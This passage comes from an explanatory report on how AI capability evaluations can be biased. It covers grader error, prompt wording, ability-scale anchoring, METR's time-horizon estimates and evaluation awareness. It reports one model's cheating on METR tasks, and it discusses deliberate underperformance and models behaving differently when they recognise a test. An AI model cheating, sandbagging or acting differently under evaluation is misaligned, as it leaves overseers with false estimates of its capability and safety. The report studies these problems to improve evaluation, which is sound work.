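With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so Shen and colleagues confine each rate to an interval calculated from the human-labelled sample. They use 75% credible intervals, which are narrow enough to reduce the variance of the estimate but add a little bias because they will sometimes exclude the true rate.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on data that also had human labels. In the first test, a small Qwen model classified toxic comments and a larger Llama model judged its decisions. In the second, a Llama model judged whether replies by Alpaca-7B, a 2023 chatbot, were unsafe. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, was up to about 9% lower than with the best existing methods that treat all responses alike. This is a modest improvement, since a 9% cut in squared error makes the typical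 error only about 5% smaller. They also tried sorting the responses by how confident the judge was and estimating separate error rates for each group. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% in the first test and by over 30% in the second, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The models tested are far weaker than those whose safety developers now worry about.

The paper's theory is more useful for deciding how many human labels to buy. If the evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates, adding judge labels can multiply the effective number of human labels only up to a limit. For a judge with the running example's sensitivity and specificity, that limit is about 3.7, so 40 human labels and an unlimited number of judge labels would give an estimate about as precise as one from 148 human labels alone.

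If the evaluators knew the error rates exactly, more judge labels would keep improving the estimate without limit. But if they fix the rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate converges to a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues show that fixing the rates at wrong values can still give better results than estimating them when the sample is small, because it reduces the scatter in the estimate. As the sample grows, the scatter shrinks but the bias remains, so estimating the rates eventually becomes the better choice.

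All of this assumes that the human labels are correct and that both samples come from the same target model. The theory also covers only error rates fixed at single values, not the intervals that Shen and colleagues recommend, which reuse the human-labelled data.

Agreement among several AI judges is a risky substitute for human labels because the judges can make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues show this with 1,000 texts that experts had classified as toxic or harmless, and that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 also labelled. The three models missed 20.5%, 33.8% and 65.5% of the toxic texts, respectively. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed about 4.5% of the toxic texts, but all three missed 14.2%. All three also wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless texts, compared with about 0.3% if their errors had been independent.

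The bounds that Chen and colleagues derive still hold when judges share mistakes. In this test, the minimums for each judge's sensitivity and specificity came from the validation data. With the measured rates as minimums, the estimated share of toxic texts ranged from 50% to 71%, which included the experts' figure of 65%. Allowing for sampling error in those rates widened the range to 47% to 74%. GPT-4, the most accurate judge, determined both ends. Neither the two weaker judges nor the detailed pattern of agreement between judges narrowed the range.

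For another 28,194 texts, the data included only the number of judges that had flagged each, and Chen and colleagues could conclude only that at least 55% were toxic.

The same approach gives a cautious version of the correction in the running example. If the sensitivity is at least 0.90 and the specificity at least 0.95, the share of correct solutions is between 0.35/0.95 and 0.40/0.90, or 0.37 to 0.44. This range still holds if the grader is more accurate on the new model than it was in the check, but not if it is less accurate. If the check covered only 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions, the minimums have to be lower to allow for that, and the range becomes 0.20 to 0.59, even with unlimited runs. With 200 of each, the range is 0.34 to 0.47, and the share of correct solutions is again clearly below 0.50.

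### Rewording the questions

Even when grading is perfect, the questions may be badly worded. Jo and Wilson measured how much wording matters by giving models the same questions in many forms. They tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks. Four were simple word puzzles, such as choosing which of two words rhymes with a third. The other four, from a harder benchmark, included spotting sarcasm and judging whether one event caused another. For each question, they drew 20 phrasings of the instructions at random from an existing collection of about 150 per task. If a task had answer options, they also shuffled their order, so the results combine the effects of wording and order.

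They then subtracted each model's average score across the rewordings from its score on the original wording. The differences reached 15 percentage points in either direction, depending on both the model and the task. On the rhyming task, for example, the original wording put the 3-billion-parameter Llama model below its average and the largest Qwen and Gemma models above theirs. So an evaluator can't correct one model's score using the effect measured on another. On individual questions, a model's success rate under a given wording typically differed from its average by 10 to 50 points.

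Rankings moved because the wording helped some models and hurt others, rather than shifting every score by the same amount. On the original questions about causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models each beat a larger model from the same family. On the reworded questions, the larger model won in both cases, as expected. Averaging over 20 wordings also narrowed the error bars, which separated some models that had looked tied.

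More capable models seem less sensitive to wording, but the evidence is limited. Jo and Wilson gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini five rewordings of each question from two tests. Scores differed by at most about 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the GPQA rewordings, which may have made them easier for it to follow. Neither model is close to today's frontier, so we can't tell from these results how much wording matters for frontier models.

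Evaluators can estimate part of the bias by rewording the questions, but the estimate depends on which rewordings they try. Jo and Wilson prove that as the number of rewordings grows, the average score approaches the true score plus the rewordings' average bias. Adding more rewordings from the same source makes the estimate more precise but does not remove that bias. The remaining bias is smaller than the original if the rewordings resemble natural questions more closely than the benchmark's own wording does. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no list of all the natural ways to ask a question.

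The developer in the running example made a promise about what the model can do when fully elicited, so the best wording matters more than the average across wordings. Suppose the model passes 40% of runs with the original wording, 44% on average across 20 wordings, and 52% with the best one. If there are no false passes, θ is at least 0.52 and the original wording suppressed at least 23% of would-be passes. The evaluators would have to choose the best wording on one set of questions and score it on another, because the highest of 20 scores will be partly luck. If the 52% holds up on the new questions, the developer has to provide the safeguards. If every wording scores about 40%, wording isn't the problem, but something else could still be suppressing passes.

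### Anchoring a scale of ability

Some evaluators compare models on a scale of underlying ability instead of a pass rate. They usually rely on *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version, the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are

a × (ability − difficulty),

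where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model gets more credit for passing hard questions, so two models with the same pass rate on different questions can have different abilities. METR's time horizons come from a related model in which the time a task takes skilled people stands in for its difficulty.

The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty. A model with ability 1 facing a question of difficulty 0 has the same chance of success as a model with ability 3 facing a question of difficulty 2. Adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so no amount of test data can determine the overall level. To set that level, analysts need an *anchor*, a value that comes from outside the test data. Jo and Wilson set the average ability of the tested models to zero. That is enough to rank the models, but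 adding several stronger ones to the comparison would lower a model's estimated ability even though the model hadn't changed.

Capability estimates can depend heavily on the choice of anchor. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimates eight capabilities for each model, such as language, planning and social cognition. Two language models first rated how much of each capability 19,535 benchmark questions demand. The method then infers a model's capabilities from which questions it passes. The model's log-odds of success are the sum of a term that depends on how far its capabilities exceed the demands and a constant called the *intercept*. Raising all of a model's capabilities by one unit and lowering its intercept by one unit leaves every prediction the same.

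Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 test-takers whose capabilities they had chosen, to see whether the method could recover those capabilities. They first gave each test-taker its own intercept, then gave all 20 the same one.

| How well the estimates matched the known values | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Relative strengths and weaknesses (correlation) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall level of capability (correlation) | 0.12 | 0.98 |
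| Correct choice of the more suitable of two test-takers | 53% | 90% |

With separate intercepts, the method could still show that a test-taker was better at language than at planning. But it gave almost no information about the test-taker's overall capability, and its choices between two test-takers for a workplace task were little better than chance. Sharing the intercept almost completely solved these problems, and the results were as good as when Prunty and colleagues supplied the true intercept.

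The shared intercept solves the problem by assuming that every model has the same chance of success when its capabilities exactly match a question's demands. Suppose a poor scaffold lowers one model's log-odds of passing by 0.41 on every question, which would turn a 50% chance of success into 40%. A separate intercept for that model could account for the loss, but with a shared intercept the method has to lower its estimates of all eight of the model's capabilities by 0.41. Refusals or deliberate underperformance would have the same effect if they lowered the log-odds equally on every question.

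The simulation couldn't reveal this weakness because all 20 artificial test-takers had the same intercept. The correlation of 0.98 shows that the anchor works when its assumption is true. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that simulating and analysing the data with the same model doesn't show whether the model's assumptions hold for real systems.

Even if the models share an intercept, the data can't determine the group's overall level of capability, because raising every model's capability and lowering the common intercept to match fits the data equally well. A correlation can't detect this error, since it stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same amount. In this method, the prior sets the group's level by centring each capability on 3.0. When Prunty and colleagues applied the method to six real systems from Google and OpenAI, the estimated capabilities averaged 3.02. The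 estimates can still support the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more capable than GPT-4o mini, if the two share an intercept, but they can't show that either is above a fixed threshold like the one in the developer's promise.

Evaluators could instead anchor the scale to the questions, for example by basing each question's difficulty on how well people answer it. New models would then no longer shift the scale. But if a poor scaffold lowered a model's performance on every question, the model would still look less able than it is, because the anchor measures the difficulty of the questions and not the effect of the scaffold.

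### A perfect grader and a withheld answer

Suppose the developer pays experts to re-mark every run in the running example, and they agree with the grader each time. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are then both 1, so the correction leaves the score at 0.40. The evaluators now know for certain that the model submitted correct solutions in 40% of its runs.

These marks could come from a model that tried its best and could solve 40% of the tasks, or from one that could solve 50% and deliberately submitted wrong answers to a fifth of those. The grader and the experts mark only what the model submitted, so both are right to fail the deliberately wrong answers. If there are no false passes, θ can still be anywhere from 0.40 to 1, the same range as before the experts' review.

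After correction for the imperfect grader, the share of correct solutions was 0.41, so θ would reach 0.50 if the model withheld about 18% of would-be passes. Before the correction, the tipping point for suppression from all causes was 20% if there were no false passes. The expert marking therefore barely changes how much withholding it would take to cross the threshold. It doesn't help with leaked answers either, because a correct solution that the model copied is still correct.

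Rewording the questions would reveal that a model is withholding ability only if it does so under some wordings and not others. To distinguish a withholding model from a less capable one, evaluators need data on which the two models would differ, such as their scores after extra training meant to bring out their best performance.

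## Time-horizon estimates under different assumptions

METR's time horizon is the fullest public example of a capability estimate recalculated under different assumptions. It converts a model's pass rates into a task length, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders as well as its own staff have changed one assumption at a time and measured how much the estimates change.

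### From pass rates to a task length

The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then makes several attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the model's passes and failures, in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

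probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the length of the task in human time, and METR estimates h and k separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1 and (t/h)^k must equal 1/4, which gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/k).

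With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The slope was about 0.6, so the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

The curve describes recorded passes and does not account for suppression or false passes. Suppose every task in the running example takes a person 8 hours, so the 50% threshold corresponds to a 50% horizon of 8 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a pass rate of 40% gives a horizon of about 4 hours. If the evaluation lost a fifth of would-be passes, θ is 0.50 and the true horizon is 8 hours. Because the curve is shallow, a modest bias in the pass rate produces a large bias in the horizon, and the earlier range for θ of 0.33 to 0.57 becomes a range of 2.5 to 13 hours.

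### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. But none of its tasks takes more than 30 hours. METR reports that its current suite, released in January 2026, has 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and that it measured how long people took on only 5 of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates.

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of the limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a decisive range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes there could raise a model's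 horizon significantly.

When long tasks are scarce, better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% time horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If a model passes 90% of its attempts at some easy tasks, a curve that predicts 99.9% for them scores about as badly as one that predicts 50%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. There are no 40-hour tasks whose results could lower the curve.

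### A slope penalty that acted as a prior

Until 3 March 2026, METR's estimates had another source of flatness, which it now regards as a mistake. Its software chose h and k to maximize

10 × log-likelihood − k²,

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the results for a given curve. The k² term penalizes steep slopes. A penalty like this has the same effect as a normal prior for k centred on zero, just as Greenland's penalties on bias correspond to priors. A slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on tasks of one minute and one day, which nobody believes. METR fixed the problem by raising the 10 to 100,000, which makes the implied prior so wide that it has practically no effect.

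Flattening a curve tilts it around the lengths where the data are concentrated. The penalty therefore tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. It generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The penalty on the slope mattered for the strongest models because METR had so few tasks long enough to challenge them. With enough tasks of varied lengths, it would have been harmless, because test results contain information about the slope. They don't identify the suppression rate, so a prior on that rate keeps its influence however many tasks there are.

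### Other curves for the same results

METR also tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. One uses the same slope for every model. Another multiplies each predicted probability by 0.995, so that a model always has some chance of failing a trivial task. The simplest uses no formula and averages the success rates on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models, which were further from the limits of the suite, generally varied less.

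METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking its predictions for the missing family. The shared slope predicted best on both of METR's measures of accuracy, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. This is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because several other methods predicted almost as well. The comparison also can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, since none of the omitted tasks was longer than that.

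All these methods use human time as the measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed a nonlinear relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Using results from 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but increases steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024. Some of the apparent growth between them may occur because difficulty barely rises over most of that range.

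### Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

The descriptions and solutions of 34 of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on the solutions. To check for this, METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks in METR's suite. Its success rate on one of them was 100%, up from 0% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 86% and from 25% to 100%.

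Either leaked answers or skill at optimization, which RE-Bench mostly tests, would explain this. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks suggested that Opus 4.6 hadn't memorized them. The model also does well on other optimization tasks. METR suspects that the successes are real and that the fall mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

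The two explanations imply different false-pass rates in the measurement equation. Dropping the public tasks is the right correction if their answers leaked, but otherwise it discards evidence of real ability. METR can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because it has no private RE-Bench tasks to compare with the public ones. It would probably learn more from a few new, unpublished optimization tasks than from thousands more runs on the old ones.

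### Errors in the human times

The task lengths contain errors. METR used tasks that several people completed to estimate that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length. When METR has no time from a successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length, and about 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4.

Errors in the task-length estimates push up the 50% horizon for the strongest models. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so a model that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did. When METR capped task lengths at 8 hours as a rough test, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

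METR can't remove the errors from its data, but it can add more and see what happens. This is the idea behind *simulation-extrapolation*, or SIMEX, which METR carried out as follows:

1. Estimate how much noise the recorded lengths already contain, separately for timed and estimated tasks.
2. Multiply the recorded lengths by extra random errors. Let x be the amount of extra noise, so that x = 1 adds as much variance as the lengths already had. Create 200 noisy data sets for each value of x, and fit the success curve to every one.
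3. Fit a formula for how the horizon changes as noise increases. METR used horizon = original estimate × e^(cx), and the simulations determine the constant c.
4. Set x to −1, which corresponds to removing all the original noise, and read off the horizon.

For Opus 4.6 with the standard curve, c is about 0.45. The formula implies that doubling the noise would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 19, and that removing the noise would lower it by the same factor, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

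| Curve used for Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon, all tasks | Corrected 50% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Some failures on trivial tasks | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Same slope for every model | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

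Each percentage compares a method's estimate after the correction with its estimate before. The four estimates are much closer together after the correction, which suggests that noise in the task lengths caused some of the earlier disagreement.

METR concludes that noise could account for 25% to 40% of Opus 4.6's horizon under the standard curve, but it warns readers not to rely on these numbers. The last step of SIMEX assumes that the formula still holds with less noise than the real data contain, and nobody can test that. When METR ran simulations that added about as much noise as it thought was already there, the 95% range of results ran from no change to a 150% increase. It can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. METR also could measure the error in its researchers' estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed, and the error may be larger for long tasks that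 nobody finished.

Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR's human times come only from successful attempts. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Applying that increase to the SIMEX estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes would bring Opus 4.6 back to roughly 10 or 11 hours. This is only a rough check, because the two corrections may overlap.

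ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people. This error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the *doubling time*, how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor and their growth rate is unaffected.

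That argument fails if the error varies with task length. For example, METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Doubling times are less robust to the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR also changed the software that runs the models but attributes relatively little of the difference to that.

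### What METR's intervals leave out

METR concluded from the March analysis that reasonable modelling choices usually give estimates inside its confidence intervals, which are very wide. Even the lowest estimate in the SIMEX table, 5 hours 9 minutes, is just inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any decision about the analysis. It calculates the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from its own tasks and results and recalculating the horizon each time.

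The intervals give a fair idea of how uncertain the estimates are, but not of which way they are likely to be wrong. For Opus 4.6, the interval extends 54 hours above the estimate and 7 hours below it, but most of METR's alternative analyses lower the estimate. An analyst who preferred one of those alternatives would also have to recalculate the interval, and much of the new interval could lie below the old estimate.

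Bootstrapping also draws only on the kinds of task that METR chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, covers real research tasks inside the company. It estimates that AI agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

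In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, which amounts to a correction for suppression.

The gap is large, but the two sets of figures measure human time differently. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast, which could shrink the OpenAI gap to a factor of about 3. Some of the remaining gap may exist because real work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

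### Four growth curves and one past

Forecasters often extend METR's trend, and their results depend on the shape they assume for it. An outside analyst refitted METR's public data using a Bayesian version of item response theory. Unlike METR, the analyst allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. With a straight line, horizons double at a constant rate. With quadratic and power-law curves, the doublings speed up over time. The fourth curve levels off.

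All four curves fitted about equally well, each with a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result) of 0.067. But their forecasts were very different. The levelling-off curve almost never reached tasks that take a person a month, whereas the others reach any length eventually. With equal weight on the two accelerating curves, the average forecast date for 80% success on tasks worth 125 years of human work was around April 2031. With the straight line, the date was about 1.7 years later. The analyst concluded that the choice between the curves, and so the forecast, depends heavily on the prior.

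A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though a single smooth curve did not fit well across a visible change of pace between the older and newer models. On its tracker, METR rejects a levelling-off curve, arguing that growth shows no sign of slowing. But it also acknowledges that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings, which is close to the analyst's point.

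The curves predict different results for future models, so those models' results will settle this disagreement. Further tests of existing models will do little to distinguish the curves.

### Two meanings of 80% success

The same reanalysis distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which a model passes a task of average difficulty for that length 80% of the time. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task of that length. These differ when some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

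Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on a typical one-hour task. A third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier and a third are harder, by the same amount in log-odds. The model passes 98.5% of its runs on the easier tasks and 20% on the harder ones. Its chance of passing a random one-hour task is the average of the three rates, about 66%. The harder tasks lower the average far more than the easier ones raise it, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. The marginal 80% horizon must therefore be shorter than an hour. The effect disappears if the model passes 50% of its runs on a typical task, because the three rates are then 94%, 50% and 6%, which average 50%.

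In the reanalysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in difficulty had the same effect as multiplying human time by 4.7, so a hard 10-minute task could be as difficult for an AI as an average 47-minute one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes. METR had originally reported about 15 minutes.

METR's data show a wide spread in success rates among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone deciding whether to give a model an arbitrary task of a given length needs the marginal horizon.

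The analyst at first said that METR's method measures roughly the typical horizon. A METR researcher replied that it is closer to the marginal horizon, because the method fits one curve to all runs on all tasks of each length, and any spread in difficulty flattens the curve. The analyst accepted that "typical" was wrong but doubted that the method measures the marginal horizon either.

A statistician who works with METR agreed the marginal definition was right. But his Bayesian model gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter. He suspected his results differed from the outside analyst's because of tasks whose lengths were only estimates. If a researcher guesses that a 5-hour task takes 1 hour, AI models will fail it more often than other 1-hour tasks. The outside analyst's model would treat it as an unusually hard 1-hour task, which widens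 the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician's model handled tasks with estimated lengths separately.

The same failures could therefore come from a task that is hard for AI or from a bad estimate of its length. METR's public data give only one length per task, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. The analyst accepted that separating them with these data would depend heavily on the prior.

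### How to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

The choice of curve changed Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by a factor of 1.5. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, the treatment of cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on its ReAct scaffold, a standard set-up in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

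| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes the model would have done honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Failed every time |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Done as well as in its honest attempts at similar tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Succeeded every time |

METR usually counts the attempts as failures, which can understate real ability, while counting them as successes risks including false passes. A company might still care about the highest figure if it only wanted to know whether the work would pass its checks.

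Discarding the attempts would give a misleading estimate if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The lowest and highest estimates resemble Manski's bounds but don't strictly bound the horizon. METR may have missed some cheating, poor elicitation may have hidden some ability, and extra successes on short tasks can lower a fitted horizon, as they did for Opus 4.6.

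METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

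The trend is a good reason to doubt the highest estimate, 270 hours. Reaching it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace of one every four months. The two models were only four months apart. But relying on the trend works like a strong prior on capability, and it would also make METR slow to recognize a real jump. The benchmark scores are not independent evidence either, because they came from OpenAI.

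A better test would replace the cheated attempts with honest ones. METR could close the exploits, clarify the rules and rerun the affected tasks, since it believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. The new runs would provide data that no scoring rule can recover from the original ones.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presented a wider set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to tell a horizon of 70 hours from one of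 270, but evaluators will still have to decide what to infer about a model's ability from a run in which it cheated.

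## What evaluation awareness does to the inference

METR had to decide how to score the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Evaluators face a similar decision when a model writes during a task that it is probably being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. If a model works differently when it recognizes a test, its score may be a poor measure of what it can do.

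*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment. The model had voiced awareness of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

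### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

To work out how awareness affected a score, an evaluator needs to know whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it mentions that it is being tested, whether its behaviour changes, and whether the change raises or lowers the score. Recognizing or mentioning a test doesn't in itself affect the score, because the grader marks only the submitted work. A model could mention the test in every run and still have the same pass rate, if its work was otherwise unchanged. Another model might never mention a test but give worse answers whenever it recognizes one, which raises the suppression rate s and lowers the pass rate.

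Awareness can also raise a score, though the rise isn't always a bias. The true success rate θ is defined for a model that is trying, so extra passes that come from trying harder are real. Extra passes are false only if the model cheated or used leaked answers, for example because it recognized a public benchmark and remembered the solutions.

Nearly all the research on evaluation awareness concerns conduct, or what a model chooses to do, such as refusing a harmful request or sabotaging a project. Conduct tests are meant to predict behaviour in real use, and the usual fear is that awareness biases them by making a model behave better during the test, so that it looks safer than it is. For judging whether a model's capability is below a threshold, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

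Developers draw conclusions from low capability scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model lacks the capabilities relevant to making novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had found in an earlier model. That reasoning holds only if the weaknesses are real. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's newer models did slightly worse on one group of biological tests and worries that evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance could be the reason, but a small drop in scores isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

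The four questions can have quite different answers for the same model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 37 open-weight models recognized tests, how much their behaviour changed and how easily researchers could control the effect. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant.

Nayan and colleagues first asked models to classify conversations as tests or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. But many benchmark questions have a distinctive format, and some models had learned to recognize it. When format no longer distinguished tests from real use, the best score was 0.622 and several of the stronger models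 did no better than guessing.

Nayan and colleagues then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. With the original wording, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. They complied 13.2% of the time when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since these opposite statements had nearly the same effect, the drop can't be due simply to models believing they were in a test. Calling the situation hypothetical made one model about 30 percentage points more compliant.

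### Bounds on θ when the model voices suspicion

Suppose the evaluators in the running example read the model's reasoning in 1,000 runs, and in 200 of them the reasoning includes a statement that the run may be a test. The model passes 120 of those 200 runs (60%) and 280 of the other 800 (35%), so its overall pass rate is still 40%. To isolate the effect of awareness, assume that nothing else biases the results.

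The evaluators could treat the 200 suspicious runs as uninformative, like runs in which the machine crashed. Under ideal conditions, the model would have 280 passes in total if it failed all 200 and 480 if it passed them all, so θ is between 0.28 and 0.48.

They could narrow this range if they checked the 120 suspicious passes for cheating and leaked answers and found none. Awareness could then only have lowered the score, so the 120 passes would be real and only the 80 suspicious failures would be in doubt. That would put θ between 0.40 and 0.48.

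Both ranges assume that the model never recognizes a test without saying so. If so, both end below 0.50 and the developer could postpone the safeguards. But if the model recognized the test without saying so in another 200 runs and failed all of them, it might have been able to pass all 200, and the upper end rises to 0.68. If it failed only 65% of them, the same rate as in the other runs where it voiced no suspicion, the upper end is 0.61.

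| What the evaluators assume | Possible values of θ |
|---|---|
| Runs with voiced suspicion are uninformative | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Awareness can only lower scores, and the model always voices it | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| Awareness can only lower scores, and another 20% of runs are silently aware | 0.40 to 0.68 |
| Runs with voiced or silent awareness are uninformative, and another 20% are silently aware | 0.08 to 0.68 |

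The developer's case for postponing the safeguards is therefore fragile. The upper end would rise from 0.48 to 0.50 if the model was silently aware of the evaluation in 20 (2% of all runs) of the 520 failures where it voiced no suspicion. With only 400 runs, sampling error alone would raise the upper end to about 0.52.

### Why 60% against 35% is not an effect of awareness

The model did much better when it voiced suspicion, and an evaluator might conclude that awareness helps it. However, the suspicious runs may have involved easier tasks. Artificial exercises are often short and clearly worded, which makes them easier to solve and easier to recognize as tests. The following made-up breakdown fits the numbers in the example exactly:

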